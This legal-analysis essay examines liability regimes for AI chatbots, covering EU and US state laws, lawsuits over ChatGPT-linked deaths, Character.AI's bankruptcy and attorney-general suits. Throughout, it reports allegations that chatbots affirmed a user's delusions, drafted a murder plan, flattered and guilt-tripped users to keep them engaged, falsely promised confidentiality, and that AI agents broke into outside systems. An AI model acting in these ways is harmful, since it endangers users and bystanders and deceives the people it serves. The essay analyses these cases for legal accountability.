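The harm condition excludes more cases. According to the European Commission's *Recital 29*, significant harm includes sufficiently important effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests. Article 5 is broader than American product liability because it counts financial loss and lets a regulator act before harm occurs. Secretly persuading people to put their savings into a risky fund could violate it, but a minute and a half of unwanted conversation wouldn't, and neither would most everyday flattery.

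Article 5 also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. A teenager's age clearly qualifies, but a widow's grief might not, even though it makes her easier to manipulate.

American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 5, 2025, requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users regularly that they are talking to an AI, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). California's law, in force since January 1, 2026, requires operators who know that a user is a minor to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to recommend a break every three hours. California did not adopt the stronger limits on manipulative engagement techniques that Washington and Oregon later did, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington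 and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

A break reminder at least interrupts a long session, but a reminder that the chatbot is an AI is less promising as a remedy for flattery. Cheng and colleagues told some people that a flattering reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person, and the reply affected both groups' judgement about equally.

Washington's law is closer to a ban on retention tactics. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, as does Oregon's, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. Under the Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225*, operators must take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that make a chatbot begin or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. The original bill, *HB 2225*, gave examples such as prompting the user to return for emotional support and using excessive praise. Because the law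 regulates the tactics themselves, guilt-tripping a 15-year-old who says goodbye could break it even if he logs off unharmed.

The protection covers only users the operator knows are minors and users of chatbots directed at minors, so it wouldn't help the widow. Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* explains that injured people can sue for an injunction and their actual damages, which a judge may increase up to threefold, subject to a $25,000 cap. But Washington's consumer protection law has traditionally required an injury to business or property, which would include the price of a subscription but might not include distress alone.

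The AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill, could strengthen such statutes because it would treat a product that violates an applicable safety statute as defective with respect to the risks the statute was meant to reduce. If a court accepted Washington's law as a safety statute, a teenager harmed by a companion chatbot's pleading wouldn't have to propose a safer design but would still have to prove that the pleading caused the harm.

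## Who else is protected, who can enforce, and can the models be combined?

A chatbot can also contribute to the death of someone who never used it. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT. According to the lawsuits that followed, the chatbot assured him he wasn't crazy and confirmed his belief that his mother was trying to kill him.

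### Victims who weren't users

If OpenAI owed Soelberg a duty of loyalty, it didn't owe that duty to his mother. Product liability isn't limited to the product's user. In *Elmore v. American Motors Corp.* (1969), a car with an allegedly defective drive shaft crossed the road and hit another car. The Supreme Court of California held that the people in the second car could also rely on strict liability. It thought bystanders deserved more protection than buyers, if anything, because bystanders can't inspect a product or choose a safer one.

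First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in state court in San Francisco, and Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* lists the same claims in both suits, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. Judge Seeborg refused to pause the federal case partly because a design that encouraged Soelberg's suicide would not necessarily have caused his violence towards his mother.

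The bank's case is part of the coordinated San Francisco proceeding. Lyons's law firm, Hagens Berman, lists her case as active and now before Judge William Orrick. No widely reported ruling has decided whether ChatGPT was defective or caused either death.

The suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University raise the same issue with strangers as the victims. A victim's widow has sued, and a survivor filed a separate federal suit in August 2026 against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT isn't a product, that the company couldn't have known what the gunman planned, and that it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). No widely reported ruling had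 decided these arguments by early December.

OpenAI's argument about knowledge has some support in older cases. In *James v. Meow Media*, the appeals court also held that the makers of violent games couldn't have foreseen that a particular player would shoot his classmates. But a game maker in the 1990s never heard from its players, whereas a chatbot company receives every message, so what it could have foreseen depends on what the user wrote and what its software detected. For example, a gunman who asks only for facts about a campus reveals much less than a man who describes his mother as an assassin.

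Two other suits may test this. In one, a woman alleges that ChatGPT fed her stalker's delusions and that OpenAI knew he was dangerous, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. The other alleges that the chatbot wrote a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" for killing her husband and getting away with it, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. If the transcripts support that allegation, OpenAI could hardly argue that it could not have known her intent. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* predicts that causation in the negligence and wrongful death claims will depend heavily on the facts of each case.

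### Loyalty has legal limits

A duty of loyalty would not have required ChatGPT to help any of these people. Legal agents only have to follow lawful instructions. An agent who injures a stranger on the principal's orders is still liable to the stranger, so loyalty to a user is no defence against a claim by the user's victim.

Some professionals must go further and protect the victim. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. Campus police questioned him and let him go, nobody warned her, and he killed her. The Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The therapist's relationship with the patient created this duty, even though the therapist had no relationship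 with the victim.

*Tarasoff* could make the fiduciary model more useful to bystanders. If a court accepted that a company running a therapy bot had taken on a therapist's role, the victim's family could argue that the company also had a therapist's duty to protect others. That argument would be much harder to make about a general chatbot, and states differ on how far even human therapists must go. Lawyers, by contrast, may reveal a client's secrets to prevent a death in most states, but they don't have to. Legislators who imposed a duty of loyalty on AI companies would need to choose between these rules. Warner's bill forbids an agent to cause foreseeable harm "to the user" and doesn't mention anyone else.

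### What stands between a victim and a remedy

Loyalty claims are harder to discover than product liability claims, because a shopper may never learn that her AI agent took a commission, whereas a family knows that someone has died. But loyalty claims may be easier to prove once discovered. A contract with a hotel chain and a record of payments could establish an undisclosed conflict, while an injured person usually needs test results, safety warnings, conversation logs and expert evidence about causation.

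Bystanders have particular trouble getting the logs. The bank acting as Adams's executor could not open her son's account, and its complaint relies on conversations he had posted on social media. Courts can order companies to keep logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) describes an order in a copyright case that made OpenAI preserve all of ChatGPT's outputs, including conversations that users might have wanted to delete. Preserving logs doesn't give every plaintiff access to them, and it conflicts with the confidentiality that a fiduciary would owe other users.

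Training records may reveal less than plaintiffs hope, because even a model's developers may be unable to explain a particular reply. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing in 2025 that when a generative system does something, "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level, why". Records can still show what a company rewarded in training, what it tested and which warnings it ignored, and that may be enough to prove carelessness or a conflict of interest.

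Arbitration clauses are a bigger obstacle to loyalty claims than to claims by bystanders. Many companies' terms require users to take disputes to a private arbitrator, one at a time, and few people would do that over $25. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that federal law generally protects such clauses even when a state considers them unfair to consumers with small claims. Adams never accepted any terms, so a clause in her son's contract should not apply to her estate's claim for her own death. Companies that aren't parties to the contract may also be unable to enforce the clause. In September 2026 a federal judge refused to order arbitration of ChatGPT users' proposed class action against Microsoft, though he dismissed their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

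Where users can sue together, hidden commissions suit a class action well because the same payment deal and biased ranking affect every user in the same way. Lawyers are also more likely to take the case when many $25 claims are combined into one worth $250 million. Injury claims are a poor fit because each plaintiff has a different medical history and different conversations, so the ChatGPT cases are separate lawsuits under one judge rather than a single class action.

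Users who lost nothing might not be able to sue in federal court, even though fiduciary law would let them claim the commission. In *Thole v. U.S. Bank* (2020), two retirees accused their pension plan's managers of disloyalty and of losing hundreds of millions of dollars. The Supreme Court held that they couldn't sue, because their fixed pensions would be the same whether they won or lost the case. A shopper whose agent took a secret commission at no extra cost to her would have to show that her case was different, perhaps by arguing, as in *Tarnowski*, that the commission belonged to her. Some state courts are less strict about who can sue.

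Insurance also affects the two models differently. Liability policies typically pay for accidental injuries, so a family may be able to collect even when the company has little money. An insurer can also demand safety tests before it offers cover. But disgorgement is often uninsurable. In *Level 3 Communications v. Federal Insurance Co.* (2001), a federal appeals court reasoned that a company made to return a wrongful gain hasn't suffered a loss. Disgorgement is therefore a better deterrent than insured damages, since the company has to use its own money, but it is also less likely to be paid if the company runs out.

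### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the defendant in *Garcia*, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owed more than $50 million and blamed high development costs. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) states that it was seeking to sell or license substantially all of its assets. In early December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* reported that a buyer had bid more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval.

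A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. People it has injured usually join the other unsecured creditors, who are paid after lenders with a claim on particular assets. Suppose a sale raises $32 million, secured lenders and lawyers take $20 million of it, and the remaining creditors are owed $60 million. They would get 20 cents on the dollar:

($32 million − $20 million) ÷ $60 million = 20%

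A family with a $10 million judgment would receive $2 million. The last two inputs are invented, but the problem is general. Once a company expects to fail, an extra $10 million of liability costs its owners nothing, because they have already lost their investment. Executives of a young company may also take risks that pay off very well if the product succeeds but leave victims unpaid if it fails.

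The bankruptcy shows why plaintiffs look for other defendants. Garcia sued Google as well as Character.AI, and Florida has sued Sam Altman personally. Legislators could also require companies that sell companion chatbots to carry insurance, as most states require of drivers. The bankruptcy isn't evidence that lawsuits destroyed Character.AI, or that damages can't deter a company as rich as Google.

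Fiduciary law might slightly improve a user's position if a company goes bankrupt. Creditors generally can't take property that the company holds in trust for someone else, so a user might recover a secret commission before the creditors are paid. But judges disagree about when to recognise such a trust, and a commission is hard to trace once the company has mixed it with other money.

In its bankruptcy sale, Character.AI was also offering users' private conversations for sale or license, along with its models and training data, according to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. In a court filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia cited a test in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me". Jones wanted the court to pause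 the sale until it knew whether the company had been entitled to use the data. The company says user data will move to the buyer, except for data from users under 18.

Damages would do little to help someone whose secrets are about to be sold. Balkin's proposal that fiduciary duties should "run with the data" would help much more, because the buyer would have to keep the seller's promises.

### The attorneys general's route

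State attorneys general have mostly sued under consumer protection law, which doesn't require them to prove that OpenAI is a fiduciary or that ChatGPT is a product. Users' arbitration clauses are unlikely to stop them. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency could sue an employer even though the worker had agreed to arbitrate. Attorneys general can also demand documents before they sue. Florida's James Uthmeier announced a subpoena to OpenAI in April 2026, about two months before he filed his case.

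In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it could give dangerous advice and encourage addiction in teenagers. He cites Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" and criticizes advertisements for not mentioning that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Florida's consumer protection statute covers deceptive, unfair and unconscionable practices. Uthmeier also uses it to enforce federal rules on children's data indirectly, by arguing that breaking those rules is unfair under state law.

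The remedies are broader than those of either private model. Florida seeks injunctions, damages, disgorgement and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted 100,000 misled users as 100,000 violations, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion, and the state wouldn't have to prove any user's losses. OpenAI would certainly dispute that way of counting.

Florida has added product liability claims. Its design claim invokes the consumer-expectations test, the balance of risks and benefits, and the existence of safer designs. These claims look weaker because strict liability normally compensates particular injured people, while Florida claims damages on behalf of its "general public". Its public nuisance claim is also doubtful. Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar claim against an opioid maker in 2021 because it thought nuisance law shouldn't regulate the sale of products.

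On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI, in complaints that share long identical passages. Like Florida, they mainly attack the company's safety claims. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states' examples of harm include poor tax advice, which ordinary product liability wouldn't cover. The states also present sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. Montana adds privacy claims, and Iowa has a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents.

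Other enforcers sued AI companies in November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) is a suit by four advocacy groups against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over incidents in which AI agents attacked outside computer systems. California's law lets private plaintiffs seek an injunction only if they have lost money or property, but the state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by spending resources to counter the defendant's conduct. Four days after the groups sued, California itself sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

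Consumer protection law also has gaps. The deception claims depend on what a company promised, so a company might reduce its legal risk by promising less instead of making its chatbot safer. Unfairness claims are harder to avoid that way. Penalties usually go to the state, and elected officials choose which companies to sue. Courts in nine or more states may also reach different conclusions about the same chatbot. By early December, none of those courts had issued a widely reported decision on the merits.

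### A federal duty of care

Senate negotiators have discussed a national duty for AI developers, but it would do little for the people in these lawsuits. In September, Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that developers of the most advanced models would have to design them to prevent "catastrophic risks". The government could block unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. A hidden commission wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk, and Adams's death probably wouldn't either.

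According to Rozen, the proposal would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. If Congress described those risks narrowly, the suits over suicides and safety claims could continue. If it described them vaguely, OpenAI would gain a new defence, but families would gain no new claim. No vote on the proposal had been widely reported by early December, with only weeks left in the session.

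Senator Hawley's plan for AI agents that hack other systems is closer to ordinary liability law. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. At the hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that existing consumer protection and tort law could hold AI companies to account, but he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Recklessness is much harder to prove than a defect, so victims could fare worse under Hawley's standard than under Ohm's unless the bill preserved their other claims.

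### Ways to combine the models

The simplest combination is to apply the duty of loyalty to conflicts of interest and defect law to injuries. Medicine already works like this. ZwillGen gives the example of a faulty MRI scanner that leads to a misdiagnosis. The patient can sue both the doctor and the manufacturer. If the doctor had also taken a secret payment for using that scanner, the patient would have a loyalty claim too. A court would only have to avoid compensating the same loss twice.

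When several companies are involved, ZwillGen would assign duties to whoever can control the risk. Developers control a model's core behaviour, while the firms that operate it control its permissions, goals and monitoring.

Another possibility, suggested by ZwillGen, is to extend the word "defect" to design choices that foreseeably produce conflicted or disloyal results, especially in systems marketed as a professional service. This would let a user sue a developer with whom she had no relationship. But defect law has its own defences. Under the risk-utility test, a company could argue that commissions pay for a free assistant whose benefits outweigh a few biased recommendations. A fiduciary can't justify a secret commission by arguing that it is useful. Courts would also have to relax the economic loss rule for the shopper to recover her $25.

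Companies could instead promise loyalty by contract, as Greenwood proposes. Consumer Reports describes three possible relationships set out by Diana Stern, a technology lawyer. The company's role ranges from fiduciary, to contractor, which owes whatever the agreement specifies, to technology provider, which supplies a tool and leaves the user with the risk. The table applies these roles to a booking agent.

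| | Fiduciary | Contractor | Technology provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes a hidden commission | Breach, even at the same price | Breach if the contract bans commissions | Probably no breach of contract, but perhaps deception |
| It books the wrong weekend | Breach if the company was careless | Breach if the contract promises accuracy | The user bears the loss if the disclaimer is valid |
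| A defect in it injures a stranger | Loyalty doesn't apply; the stranger can sue in tort | The contract can't remove the stranger's claim | The disclaimer can't remove the stranger's claim |

The contractor model has a constitutional advantage. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), newspapers named a source after promising him anonymity, and the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment didn't prevent him from suing over the broken promise. A company that had promised impartial advice would likewise find it hard to use free speech as a defense if a user sued over a slanted answer. A duty of loyalty based on a company's own promise therefore avoids much of the difficulty Balkin faced in justifying one imposed by law.

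The contractor model's weakness is that the companies write the promises. The more a company gains from steering users, the less reason it has to offer useful promises, and users would need the independent audits that Consumer Reports describes to know whether a company was keeping its word. A legislature could strengthen the model by prescribing a few minimum terms, such as a ban on undisclosed commissions, and letting companies compete to promise more.

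### Where the duties would clash

Combining the models would sometimes give a company conflicting duties. Suppose an adult tells an assistant that he is thinking of suicide and asks it not to tell anyone. A fiduciary duty of confidentiality would favour keeping his secret. If he dies, his family could argue in a product liability claim that a safer design would have alerted somebody, much as the Raines complain that OpenAI never notified them about Adam. The case for telling parents is stronger when the user is a child, but weaker if the child is afraid of them.

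Threats to other people create a similar problem, and the number of users makes it worse. Suppose 100 million people use an assistant and 100 of them are planning a killing. A detector that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one harmless user in 10,000 would produce:

100 × 90% = 90 correct alerts

99,999,900 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 10,000 false alerts

More than 99% of the people reported would be harmless. Many would be novelists or people venting about an ex-husband. Armed police might visit some of them. Human reviewers could remove most of the mistakes, but only by reading thousands of private conversations.

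The law could reduce the conflict by setting an order of responses. The assistant could first refuse dangerous help and encourage the user to contact someone. The company would pass a conversation to a trained reviewer only if there were signs of serious danger, and would contact outsiders only if the reviewer found a specific and imminent threat. Companies should tell users about this exception before they confide anything. A company that followed the procedure carefully could have a defence against claims of both betrayal and neglect. Without such a rule, companies would probably report too many people to avoid lawsuits over deaths, because someone wrongly reported usually has a much smaller claim than a bereaved family.

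### Would product liability displace professional duties?

ZwillGen worries that product liability will displace professional duty as software replaces human experts. A patient whose doctor takes a drug company's money has a complaint even if the drug works. If a clinic replaced the doctor with software that favoured the same drug, the patient might have a claim only if the software injured her. ZwillGen fears that loyalty could eventually become just another item on a product compliance checklist.

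This is a serious worry about firms that already owe professional duties. The best answer is to keep those duties with the firm, whether a person or software does the work, as Ayres and Balkin proposed. A clinic that used software would still have to refuse the drug company's money, and would have to ask its supplier whether anyone had paid for the software's recommendations. The patient could also sue the developer over a defect, but that claim would not replace the clinic's duties.

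The worry is weaker where no professional was involved. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash because she can't afford a doctor has no professional relationship to lose, and a product claim would protect her more than a disclaimer does. The danger is that legislators might treat safety rules as sufficient and give AI companies immunity from other claims in exchange. The AI LEAD Act avoids this by letting states keep stronger protections.
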